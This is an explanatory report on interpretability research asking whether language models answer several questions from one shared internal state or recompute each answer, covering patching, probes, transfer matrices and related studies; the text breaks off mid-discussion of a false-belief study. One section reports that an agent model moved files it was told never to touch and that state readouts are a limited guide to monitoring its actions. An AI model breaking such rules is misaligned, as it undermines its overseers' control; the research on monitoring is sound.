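# Do Language Models Answer Different Questions from a Shared Internal State or Compute Each Answer Afresh?

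## The question and the parts of a transformer it concerns

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its open questions is how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer several questions about the same text. A model may draw every answer from one internal record of the situation the text describes, or it may keep no such record and work out each answer from the text only after the question arrives.

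Suppose a user pastes this story into three separate conversations: *The coin is in the drawer. The key is in the drawer. The ring is in the tin. Anna moves the coin to the tin.* The user asks one question in each. Where is the coin? How many things are in the tin? Are the coin and the ring together? The right answers are the tin, two, and yes. A competent model gives all three, and it could do so either from a shared internal state or by computing each answer afresh.

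If the model keeps an internal record, it works out where things are while it processes the story. By the end of the story, some part of its activity represents the arrangement (key in the drawer, coin and ring in the tin). The model then answers each question from this record, by looking up the coin, counting what is in the tin, or comparing two places. If an experimenter could change only the coin's entry back to the drawer, all three answers would change, to "the drawer", "one" and "no".

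If the model has no record of the arrangement, it works out each answer from the story's text. To answer the *where* question, it finds the sentences that mention the coin and takes the place from the latest one. To answer the counting question, it finds the mentions of the tin. To answer the *together* question, it might compare two places or use something cruder, such as whether both words occur near the same place name. These procedures share no intermediate result, but their answers would still mostly agree because the same story constrains them all.

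This report calls the account without a record *query-local reconstruction*. On this account, the model assembles each answer from the context and its weights once it has the question, without relying on a content-bearing state that it also uses for other questions. This is the null hypothesis, since a model must be able to retrieve things from its context anyway and the account requires little more. The rival hypothesis is that the model has a *shared portable mediator*, an internal state that carries one content, that the model uses for several tasks, and that keeps its causal effect when an experimenter moves it to a new context. Both labels are descriptive, and the studies use other terms. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts incremental and non-incremental tracking in stories about objects in boxes. Work on learning from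 examples in a prompt refers to transferable task representations. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) raises the same issue for facts from memory. If a question names Kenya and China and asks for the first country's continent, the model might retrieve only Africa, or it might keep both continents available and select one.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. This running vector at a token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer is an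 activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. To write more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and at every position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. (A query in this sense has nothing to do with the user's question.) The head at position t compares its query q_t with the key k_s of every position s up to and including t, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values v_s with those weights:

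output_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} a_{ts} · v_s, where a_{ts} is proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

and d is the length of the key vectors. The condition s ≤ t is the causal mask: a position has access to itself and to earlier positions, never to later ones. Since later text cannot alter the keys and values of earlier tokens, software keeps them. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a model computes them for every prompt token at every layer and afterwards attends to them without processing the prompt again. This key-value memory is the only route by which the story can influence what happens at the question.

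### Reading a state and changing it

A mediator is an intermediate variable through which an input affects an output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, measure its importance by its indirect effect. Run the model on the story x, set the component Z to the value z′ that it takes on another story x′ (say, one in which Anna leaves the coin alone), and see how far some measure m of the output moves, for instance the probability of "tin":

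IE = m(Z = z | x) − m(do(Z = z′) | x)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has forced on the model.

Activation patching takes z′ from a run on another input. In the example Lincroft and colleagues use, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum run with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to Paris, that activation was enough to produce the change in that context. Ablation instead sets the component to zero or to its average over many inputs. This shows whether an answer depends on the component, but not which content the component carried.

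A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some piece of information, such as the coin's place, from the model's activations without changing them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) warns that the classifier may learn to do the task itself, which can make the model seem to represent information it doesn't. Even if the probe only reads the information, it shows only that the information is available. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) points out that a probe's high accuracy is not evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

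### What the questions share in any case

Part of the answer follows from the causal mask alone. Let x₁, …, x_n be the tokens of the story and h(s, l) the residual stream at position s after layer l. The mask makes h(s, l) a function of only x₁, …, x_s, so it cannot depend on a question that comes after the story. Three prompts that open with the same story and end with different questions therefore have the same h(s, l), and the same keys and values, at every story position in every layer.

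Companies that run language models save a lot of money this way. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an NVIDIA L4 graphics card running an 8-billion-parameter model has room for at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens, or 139 if 90% of each prompt is a shared opening that the software stores once. In *Fairway*, Alikhani, Takbir and colleagues (2026) replayed questions about financial filings, with about 1,500 tokens of retrieved passages in every prompt. For about half of the requests, the system had already processed and stored everything before the question, so it only had to process the few tens of tokens in the question itself.

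All three questions about the coin draw on a shared state in the sense that they use the same stored vectors. This would be true even if the vectors held little beyond the words and their order, so it does not decide between the two accounts. The dispute is over whether the vectors already contain organised content that does not depend on the question, such as the coin's present place, or only material that the model puts together later. Without the story's fourth sentence, in which Anna moves the coin, a trace of "The coin is in the drawer" would already be the answer to the *where* question, and the two accounts would be very hard to tell apart. After the move, the coin's place depends on two sentences and their order, and the number of things in the tin appears in no sentence.

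The architecture does not guarantee portability in the same way. If a new passage comes before two that have already been processed, the engine that Alikhani and colleagues describe discards its stored vectors for both and recomputes them, because the same words have different vectors after a different opening. The content of those vectors may still carry over, and some systems do reuse passages from the middle of a prompt.

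Processing the story before the question can also make a model's answers worse. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models from early 2025 each prompt twice, so that the second copy of the context came after the first copy of the question. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, this helped significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and hurt in none. When asked for the 25th name in a list of fifty, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21 to 97 per cent correct. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. Apparently the first pass had not left each name's number in a form that the model could use to answer the question, which is modest evidence for reconstruction. But repetition also lets the model process every part of the context using the parts that come after it. *PARTREP* (2026) attributes the benefit to this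 general asymmetry between early and late tokens, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with the question.

Another reason to doubt the shared record is that developers train these models to predict the next token. Where the coin ended up is often irrelevant to that token, so a model may have little reason to work it out in advance. Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could still come to hold useful information early. Under *pre-caching*, errors at later positions affect what the model learns to compute at earlier ones, since attention connects them, and the model learns to prepare information it does not yet need. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, information computed to predict the next token also happens to be useful later. Wu and colleagues tested this by blocking the training signal from later positions. On an artificial task that rewarded preparation, models trained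 with the full signal reached errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while models trained without it stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero. On ordinary language, a model of GPT-2's size performed almost as well with the signal blocked, which favours breadcrumbs, but pre-caching grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another source of features. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others where it is useless. They trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and found that it represented squares with no bearing on the next legal move, though less well than other squares. For those squares, the training signal from predicting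 the next move had no effect distinguishable from zero, and the representation came from the other two sources. The training objective therefore does not rule out a question-independent record, but it suggests that such a record would be patchy, and best where it is most often useful for prediction.

### Three degrees of sharing

Researchers who report that two tasks "share" something inside a model can mean claims of very different strength.

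The weakest form of sharing is shared machinery, where the same heads, neurons or subspaces (sets of directions in the residual stream) take part in both tasks. A head that copies a word from an earlier sentence may help answer both the *where* question and the *together* question while copying different words for each. Its involvement in both does not show that the answers draw on a common record.

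A shared coding format is a stronger condition, in which the same vector stands for "tin" during both questions. The model may still compute that vector separately for each question. This makes every transplant experiment harder to interpret, because a researcher could copy the vector from one run into the other and see the expected effect even though no common record existed before either question.

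If a model has a shared state, the same set of activations carries the content, and the model uses it to answer every question. When the questions are asked in separate conversations, activations can be shared only at tokens before the question, because later activations depend on which question was asked. The mediator hypothesis requires that the state be both shared and portable.

One degree of sharing does not reliably lead to the next. Tang and colleagues found that one model used partly different attention heads for two kinds of sentence in their box stories, but those heads passed information about position through equivalent subspaces.

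### Text the model has written

A model can also share a state between questions by writing it down. Once it has written "the coin is now in the tin", that sentence is part of the context for everything that follows. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small model to multiply large numbers in written steps, then altered single digits in its working. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the product of 8493 and 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. But when multiplying by one, the model often just copied the other number, whatever the altered carry was.

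Mouseli and Moayedi saw the same dependence in a file-management task where the rule was never to touch a locked file. They gave Qwen3-8B reasoning that it had written for a version of the history in which a certain file was unlocked. The model then moved the file in 43 of the 114 cases where the history listed it as locked, but never did so with its own reasoning. Written notes also go out of date, and the model may not follow them even when they are accurate. With an accurate table of locks placed right before the command, it still broke the rule in 32 per cent of its attempts, compared with 6 per cent with its own reasoning. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes written tokens as a persistent state for later passes, but notes that the state may be wrong and that later computation may not use it.

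This mostly complicates research on internal states. If a model writes out the arrangement before it answers, or answers all three questions in one conversation, its answers can agree because they are based on the same visible text. An experimenter has to prevent the model from writing such text or hold the text fixed.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose an engineer builds a monitor that reads the coin's place correctly whenever the model answers *where* questions, or finds an edit that changes those answers as intended. If the model uses the same internal state to count, compare and act, the engineer has reason to trust the monitor and the edit on those tasks too. If it computes each answer separately, success on *where* questions doesn't show that either will work elsewhere.

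Some evidence supports this worry. Mouseli and Moayedi took one history and appended either a question about a file's lock or a prompt for the next command. They then patched in activations from a version of the history with the opposite lock value. For Qwen3-8B, patching the history recovered up to 57 per cent of the difference in the action but much less of the difference in the answer, which depended mainly on the tokens of the question. They conclude that a readout of the state is a limited guide to what the agent will do. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since the question names the file, which gives the model a place to gather its lock value, while the command prompt is only a short marker. Edits have a similar limitation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that vectors taken from a model's choices in one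 risk task kept about 7 per cent of their effect in another, and did not change how the model described its own attitude to risk.

Model size may also matter. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models' reported estimates with their continuations. In the smaller models, a stated rate affected only the estimate, and a record of outcomes affected only the continuation. In Qwen3-32B, the estimate followed the record too. A monitor that fails to carry over in a small model might therefore carry over better in a large one, so engineers would have to check it at each size.

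## What each hypothesis predicts

An edit that works on one question may fail on another, and the two accounts disagree about when this should happen. A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, makes the disagreement exact. Let X be the story, Q₁ to Qₙ the questions, each in a conversation of its own, and Y₁ to Yₙ the answers. If the model has a shared mediator Z, the graph for every question i is

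X → Z → Yᵢ ← Qᵢ

with the same Z each time. Under query-local reconstruction, each question has its own intermediate state:

X → Zᵢ → Yᵢ, with further arrows Qᵢ → Zᵢ and Qᵢ → Yᵢ

In the shared account, Z = g(X) and Yᵢ = f(Z, Qᵢ). In the reconstruction account, Zᵢ = gᵢ(X, Qᵢ) and Yᵢ = f(Zᵢ, Qᵢ), so the question Qᵢ helps determine the intermediate state Zᵢ as well as the answer Yᵢ.

In the coin story, Z is the final arrangement, and z′ is the same arrangement with the coin back in the drawer. If an experimenter sets Z to z′, the shared account predicts Yᵢ = f(z′, Qᵢ) for every question, including questions nobody considered when looking for Z. For instance, the answer to "How many things are in the drawer?" should change from one to two. The answer to "Where is the key?" should still be "the drawer". This unchanged answer matters as much as the changed ones, because an edit that scrambled the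 story would probably change it too.

Under reconstruction, if the experimenter sets Z₁, the place the model looked up for the *where* question, Y₁ changes to "the drawer" and every other answer stays the same, because no path leads from Z₁ to them. The counting conversation does not contain a Z₁. Copying the activation to the corresponding position there overwrites something with another purpose, so it should have either no effect or an unpredictable one.

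Both accounts predict that Y₁ will change, because something between the story and the answer has to carry the coin's location. A search for components that alter the *where* answer should therefore succeed whichever account is true. The evidence that distinguishes the accounts comes from questions that were not used in the search.

In a real model, a shared record may not be the only route to the answer, because attention at the question can also reach the words of the story directly. This adds an arrow X → Yᵢ to the first graph. Setting Z would then change only some answers, or change them only partly, even though the record exists and the model uses it.

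The other complication is that some interventions change every answer for a trivial reason. Mueller and colleagues point out that setting a full layer to the value it takes on another input produces exactly that input's output. An experimenter who replaces all the keys and values stored for the story has likewise given the model a different story. Even replacing the trace of one word, "tin" in the fourth sentence, may amount to rewriting that sentence, and every procedure that uses the sentence will then give a new answer. A change in every answer is evidence for a shared state only if the experimenter altered what the model had derived from the sentences and left the traces of their wording alone.

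### The transfer matrix

With several tasks, an experimenter can fit an intervention on each task and test it on all the others. The results form a transfer matrix T, where Tᵢⱼ is the effect on task j of an intervention fitted on task i. The diagonal entries come from testing each intervention on new examples of its own task. A convenient measure of effect is the share of trials in which the answer to task j becomes the one that z′ implies. Mueller and colleagues call this kind of agreement between expected and actual changes counterfactual faithfulness.

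Take four tasks in this order: where the coin is, whether the coin and the ring are together, how many things are in the tin, and whether the tin holds more than the drawer. The ideal patterns are:

```
diagonal        full          blocks
1 0 0 0        1 1 1 1        1 1 0 0
0 1 0 0        1 1 1 1        1 1 0 0
0 0 1 0        1 1 1 1        0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1        1 1 1 1        0 0 1 1
```

Reconstruction predicts the diagonal pattern, and a single shared state predicts the full one. Blocks would appear if the model used one record per object for the first two tasks and a separate tally per container for the other two. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tested 56 pairs of tasks and found that the pairs with high transfer formed a cluster of procedural tasks with similar output structures, so a block may also reflect the form of the answers rather than their content.

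A row of zeros is not conclusive evidence for reconstruction, because it can also occur when the model has a record of the arrangement. Suppose the model answers the *together* question by comparing two entries in that record. A search for whatever changes the answer may find the result of the comparison, a state meaning "same place". Changing this state to "different places" affects only the *together* answer, because the state is downstream of the record. An intervention fitted on the *where* question might change the record itself, and therefore all four answers. T₁₂ would then be high and T₂₁ low, although both tasks use the same record.

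### One number for the whole matrix

Comparing matrices is easier with a summary. Let *on* be the mean of the diagonal entries, *off* the mean of the others, and *control* the success rate of a matched control, such as a change of equal size in a random direction. The control-corrected sharing index is

S = (off − control) / (on − control)

It is 0 when interventions do no better on other tasks than the control does, and 1 when they work as well on other tasks as on their own. As an invented example, take on = 0.90, off = 0.30 and control = 0.10. Then

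S = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Real results can fall in this middle region. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), directions learned on a colour task closed 0.736 of the targeted gap on that task, and directions learned on a material task closed 0.214 of that same gap.

It is tempting to read 0.25 as "a quarter shared", but very different matrices produce it. Four tasks have twelve off-diagonal entries, and each of these invented sets has a mean of 0.30:

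- All twelve entries are 0.30. Every intervention carries over weakly to every other task.
- Four entries are 0.70 and eight are 0.10. The tasks form two pairs, with strong transfer inside each pair and none between them.
- Three entries are 0.90 and nine are 0.10. If the three lie in one row, a single intervention works on every task as well as on its own, and the other three work only at home. If they lie in one column, a single task responds to everything.

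The single full row would be the best evidence for a shared state in this list. The single full column might be no evidence, because the answer to a yes-or-no question could flip under almost any disturbance if the model has little confidence in it. Each task also needs its own control, since a disturbance will produce the right answer by chance more often when there are only two possible answers.

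The index is also unreliable when the interventions barely work. If on = 0.16, off = 0.13 and control = 0.10, the index is 0.5, twice its value in the first example, even though the entries differ by only a few trials in a hundred. An entry of 0.30 could mean that the edit succeeded completely on 30 per cent of the stories, or that it would have succeeded on all of them if the model had not also used the text. Anyone reporting S should print the matrix next to it.

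### What to intervene on

The pattern in the matrix depends partly on which kind of component, or mediator, the experimenter sets. Mueller and colleagues compare kinds of mediator by four criteria. *Sparsity* means using as little of the network as possible, *generality* means accounting for the widest range of data, *selectivity* means accounting for the phenomenon in question and little else, and *faithfulness* means matching what the original model computes. These criteria conflict, so the best mediator is a compromise.

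A shared mediator must generalize across tasks. It must also be selective, so that changing the model's representation of the coin's location doesn't also change that of the key's. Mueller and colleagues note that studies seldom measure generality, because doing so requires carefully made examples from outside the original data. They also note that researchers often don't measure selectivity, because they assume it follows from faithfulness and sparsity.

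Full layers score well on generality but badly on selectivity. They carry so much of the input that swapping them tends to fill the whole matrix, even if the model computes each answer afresh.

Individual neurons and attention heads are easy to list and test one at a time, but most respond to several unrelated things. When an experimenter disables one head, others may compensate, which makes the model's answers seem to depend on that head less than they do.

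Directions and subspaces that do not line up with single neurons can isolate a concept more precisely, but an experimenter usually has to find them by optimisation, and the optimised component can represent a concept that the model did not have. The component may also be too narrow. If it is fitted only on *where* questions, it is not optimised to work for counting as well, so the matrix may come out diagonal even though a shared record exists.

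Coarse mediators are thus biased towards the shared account, and narrow, fitted ones towards the null. Results that go against that bias are the most persuasive, such as when intervening on a small subspace fitted on *where* questions also changes the counts correctly.

Mueller and colleagues also hold that a good causal explanation accounts for the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. By that standard, one Z that explained all the answers would be a better explanation than n separate states. This is a good reason to look for Z, but it isn't evidence that the model has one, because next-token training doesn't reward a network for being easy to explain.

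### A strong null and a weak null

The null hypothesis has two versions, which differ in how much the procedures g₁, …, gₙ overlap. Under the strong null, they don't overlap at all, so the model uses different heads, neurons and subspaces for each task. Under the weak null, they can overlap to any degree, and could even be one procedure g that the model runs afresh on the story and each new question. Even then, the model has no content-bearing state that several answers depend on.

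The strong null, taken literally, is false of every transformer, because the same weights process every prompt and the same last step converts vectors into words. It becomes a serious hypothesis only if we limit it to components that matter for these tasks in particular and exclude those that take part in nearly everything. Even then it is easy to refute, and refuting it doesn't establish a shared state.

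| Observation | Strong null | Weak null | Shared mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to different questions agree | fits | fits | fits |
| Disabling one head harms two tasks | conflicts | fits | fits |
| A vector for "tin", copied from the *where* run into the *together* run after the question, changes the answer as intended | conflicts | fits | fits |
| Changing one state formed before the question, with the traces of the wording intact, changes answers to new questions as its content implies | conflicts | conflicts | fits |

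The second row concerns shared machinery, such as a head that copies different words for different questions. Ablating such heads could fill the entire transfer matrix even under the weak null, so the interventions have to insert specific new content and test for the specific answers that follow from it.

The third row concerns a shared coding format, which can let a transplant succeed and fill off-diagonal entries without any common record. An intervention made after the question therefore can't count against the weak null, however well it transfers, so a test of the weak null has to intervene on the tokens before the question.

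### Why agreement between answers refutes neither null

A model that says the coin is in the tin will usually also say that the tin holds two things. The story and the weights influence both answers whether or not the answers come from one picture of the scene, so their agreement doesn't show that the model has such a picture. In the graph for reconstruction, X has an arrow to every Zᵢ, and the weights shape every gᵢ. Even under reconstruction, the answers will vary together across many stories because the stories vary.

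The same is true of mistakes, which look like better evidence because the text does not dictate them. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a set of stories are easy and half are confusingly worded. On each of two questions the model is right 95 per cent of the time for easy stories and 55 per cent for confusing ones, and within each group its errors on the two questions are independent. It is then wrong on a quarter of all trials for each question, and wrong on both in

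(0.05² + 0.45²) / 2 = 0.1025

of them. Given an error on the first question, the chance of an error on the second is 0.1025 / 0.25, or 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent overall. Nothing connects the two answers except the difficulty of the story.

The weights can have a similar effect. A model that tends to favour the first place it reads about will answer one question by saying the coin is in the drawer, and another by counting it among the drawer's contents. The two wrong answers will be consistent, as if both came from one false record.

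Sampling many answers about the same story cannot distinguish the two accounts. The stored vectors for the story are identical each time and the model draws each answer separately, so answers in separate conversations are statistically independent under both accounts. To separate the accounts, an experimenter has to change the candidate state directly while holding the story and the weights constant, so that neither can explain any change in the answers.

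Contradictory answers are no more decisive. The model could have a correct record and count badly from it.

### What training should produce

There are theoretical arguments for both accounts. The argument for reconstruction compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that carries only a fixed-size state from one token to the next. A recurrent network has to compress the story into that state because it has nothing else to answer from, whereas a transformer can go back to the stored tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress what they have read.

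They make this precise with the idea of a belief state. A state bₜ, computed from the first t tokens, is a belief state if it predicts the future as well as those tokens do:

E[f(future) | bₜ] = E[f(future) | x₁, …, xₜ] for every bounded function f of the future tokens

A belief state at the last word of the coin story would be enough to answer any question that might plausibly follow. Training a transformer on next-token prediction alone does not guarantee that it will form one. Teoh and colleagues add a second objective, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. If the model meets both objectives perfectly, its final-layer vectors must be belief states, because one can then predict the next token from the current vector, use both to compute the next vector, and repeat until the text ends. *Relational Attention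 for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses the same second objective for the same reason.

This counts in favour of the null, but belief states may still form even though they are not guaranteed. The shared account also doesn't require a belief state, which holds everything in one vector at one position. A shared record could be spread over the story, with the coin's place stored at one word and the key's at another, and a transformer without belief states could still have such a record.

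The argument for a shared state comes from work on systems that do many tasks at once. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a system that receives noisy measurements of a hidden point x* with D coordinates. The system has to answer many yes-or-no questions about which side of a boundary the point lies on, and it reads all its answers from one internal state Z(t). They prove that Z(t) must encode the best estimate of x* itself if three conditions hold: the system reports the correct probability for every question, the measurements contain some noise, and the boundaries point in enough different directions to span the space, which takes at least D boundaries.

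A probability close to one half means that the estimate is near the boundary, and a probability close to one means that it is far inside, so each answer gives a distance. The proof uses these distances to locate the estimate, much as someone could locate a town by knowing how far it lies from two non-parallel roads and on which side of each. This requires noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would give no distance. For imperfect systems with independent errors, the deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) reaches the compatible result that when tasks depend on the same underlying variables, the optimal solution represents those variables separately.

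The theorem shows what a common state must contain if a model answers from one, but it doesn't show that language models do. The system of Vafidis and colleagues reads every answer from a single Z(t) at the same moment, and the GPT-2-type transformers they trained also had to give all the answers together. A chatbot gets one question, after the story, and can do a great deal of computation before it answers. If Z(t) stands for everything the model has stored about the story, the theorem is trivially satisfied, because one can recover the text from the stored vectors and the text determines the answers.

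Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, asks which differences between situations next-token training forces a model to respect. His *task ecology* is the range of contexts in the training text, each of which acts as a small test. Let W be the state of the world, C the context and T the next token. An encoding p assigns a code to each state of the world and may give several states the same code. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach with that encoding is

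L*(p) = H(T | C, W) + I(T; W | C, p(W))

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the predictor knows the exact state. The second is the information about the next token that is lost by merging states. It is zero if and only if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in practically every training context.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the coin is equally likely to be in the tin or the drawer, and that one context in a thousand settles the next word by where it is. A predictor that merges the two states gives each word a probability of one half there and loses one bit, or 0.001 bits per context on average. Dalla Riva then adds a price β for each bit of distinction that the encoding preserves. Keeping two groups of states apart pays only if

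average predictive gain > β · h(λ)

where λ is the share of the first group and h(λ) the entropy of the split, which is one bit for an even split. In the example, the distinction survives only if β is below 0.001. Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training minimises this sum; it is a model of a pressure towards simplicity.

One of his experiments shows how strongly the training text matters. He trained very small models on Lisp code, none of it labelled as valid or invalid, and tested whether they predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets scrambled. The difference in loss was −0.002, in effect zero, when the training text had no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. Later training can add distinctions in the same way. In his framework, mixing in new tasks can split states that the model had merged but never merges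 states that the old mixture kept apart.

None of this decides between a shared record and reconstruction, because Dalla Riva defines an encoding by the model's behaviour, not its activations. An encoding is a partition of situations in which two situations fall in the same cell if the model makes the same predictions for both. He states that hidden states are at most a way to observe this partition. A model that looks up the coin's place anew for every question distinguishes "tin" from "drawer" just as well as a model with a record. The theory is more useful for choosing what to test, since neither account has anything to explain if two situations never lead to different answers. It also requires the same weights for every task. If an engineer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for counting, the encoding may differ between the copies, and a diagonal transfer matrix would then be little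 evidence of how either copy answers several questions.

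## Behavioural tests: do answers to different questions agree?

The easiest test is to compare a model's answers without examining its internals. Both accounts predict that the answers will mostly agree, so experimenters look for disagreement. They hold fixed everything that should determine the answer (such as the facts of a story or the payoffs of a game), vary the wording, the framing or the form of the reply, and measure how much the answers change. If a model worked from one record of the facts and read it reliably, its answers would hardly change.

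Rewording the coin story tests whether the model extracts the same content from different descriptions, because it has to build any record of the story from that text. If only the question is reworded, none of the story's stored vectors change, so any change in the answer must come from what the model does once it reaches the question.

### One game in forty wordings

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) varied the description of seven standard problems from experimental economics. In the Dictator game, for example, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the Ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. Each problem had 40 versions with the same rules and payoffs but different stories and styles. A prompt has two parts, e = (x, z), where x is everything that affects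 the payoffs, such as the stake, and z is the rest, such as whether the text calls the player who divides the money "Employee 47" or "Player A". A model's behaviour is portable if its choices depend only on x.

To measure this, Dong and colleagues fitted two linear regressions that predict the model's choice from x. One used data pooled from several versions of a game, and the other used data from a single version that the pool left out. They then applied both to fresh data from the left-out version. This gives two distributions, P and Q, over pairs of predicted and actual choices, and the measure is the total variation distance between them:

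TV(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all scores f between 0 and 1

Here f scores each pair of predicted and actual choices. If the distance is 0.3, swapping one regression for the other changes the average of any such score by at most 0.3. If the distance is zero, an observer who knows only the other versions can predict the model's choices in the new version as well as an observer who has studied the new version directly.

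Four models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) had a mean distance of 0.373 when they answered directly and 0.326 when they first reasoned step by step in writing (chain of thought). The differences between games were far larger, with a mean of 0.05 for choices between lotteries and between 0.46 and 0.53 for the four games about sharing, trust and cooperation. Chain of thought cut the distance by 80 per cent in games with an explicit payoff matrix, but raised it by 2 per cent in the Dictator game and by 21 per cent in the Ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can either focus the model on the payoffs or strengthen the influence of the story around them.

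The distances look large partly because of how they are measured. The actual choices are the same in P and Q, so only the predictions differ, and total variation counts two predictions as different when they fall into different bins, regardless of how far apart they are. Two regressions fitted to different samples of identical behaviour would also disagree a little. Another check in the same paper suggests a smaller difference. Letting the regression also use the identity of the version raised the share of variance it explained by only 0.076 without chain of thought and 0.034 with it.

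On balance, the result favours reconstruction, but only over one kind of shared state. The models apparently don't reduce each description to a payoff table and then choose from it. They could still keep a detailed record of each scene, which would differ between a manager sharing money with an employee and two strangers in a laboratory, even if the payoffs matched. The ranking of the games fits this reading, since a lottery involves little social detail. Nobody asked the models several questions about the same scene.

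### The last words of a request

Facts that a model has learned in training can depend on wording much more sharply. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models, mainly Pythia-410M, invented facts in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B.") while another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage both copies learned new facts, all of them as statements. The share of new capitals that each copy then produced was as follows:

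| Request | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| The capital of X: | 0.200 | 0.996 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.002 | 0.970 |

The copy that had seen only statements had learned the facts, as the first row shows. When Jang and colleagues changed the ending of its worst request from a colon to "is", accuracy rose from 0.002 to 0.814. Across sixteen request forms, accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.97 as the number of final words the request shared with the training sentence increased from one to four. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request made no difference, and four times as much training on the new facts didn't help. Practice with five request forms also had limits. One of the five, "Capital of A: B.", differs from the request in the last row only by a dash, and on the less familiar "X's capital is", even the practised copy's accuracy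 was only 0.165.

This half of the study supports reconstruction. If the model first retrieved the capital into a common state and then fitted it to the request, it should still give the answer when the prompt ends in a colon instead of "is". The model seems instead to have learned a retrieval that particular prompt endings trigger.

The other half is weaker evidence for a shared state than it first appears. Jang and colleagues copied the hidden state just before the answer from a successful request into the failing one, which raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. Copying a state from a different fact worked almost as well (0.951), as did copying one from a request about a currency (0.946), while a random state of the same size had no effect. Most of the effect came from a single direction, the difference between the states of prompts that end in "is" and prompts that end in a colon. Adding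 that direction raised accuracy to 0.921, and a direction derived from birth-year facts did nearly as well for capitals (0.910).

But the transferred state doesn't carry the content of any fact. When it comes from a request about another country, the model still gives the right capital for the country in its own prompt, whereas a mediator that carried the answer would have produced the other country's capital. The direction triggers retrieval, and the model still has to retrieve each fact separately. This shared mechanism is evidence against the strong null but doesn't affect the case for the weak null.

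Other models may depend less on the switch. In the same test, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60 per cent of the list-style requests before any intervention.

### Several questions about one story

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to the case of the coin. They used 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is away. In others, David sees the move. The models had to complete sentences such as "David thinks the wine is in the", which tests whether they allow for his false belief when he has missed the move. They also completed sentences about where the object was at the start and at the end, who first put it there, who moved it, and where Marta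 thinks it is. Rivière and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

They mainly studied Olmo2 13b, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. It learned to report the object's locations before it learned to answer the false-belief questions, and it ended up better at reporting locations. We would expect this order if the model built a record of the scene and later learned to derive beliefs from it, but also if questions about locations are just easier.

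The model's mistakes are harder to reconcile with a single record. It could identify who moved the wine to the fridge, but it tended to name Marta instead of David as the person who had first put it in the garage. Yet it did fairly well on David's outdated belief that the wine was still in the garage, which a reader would normally infer from David having put it there and missed the move. When the sentence began "Marta thinks", the model favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine herself.

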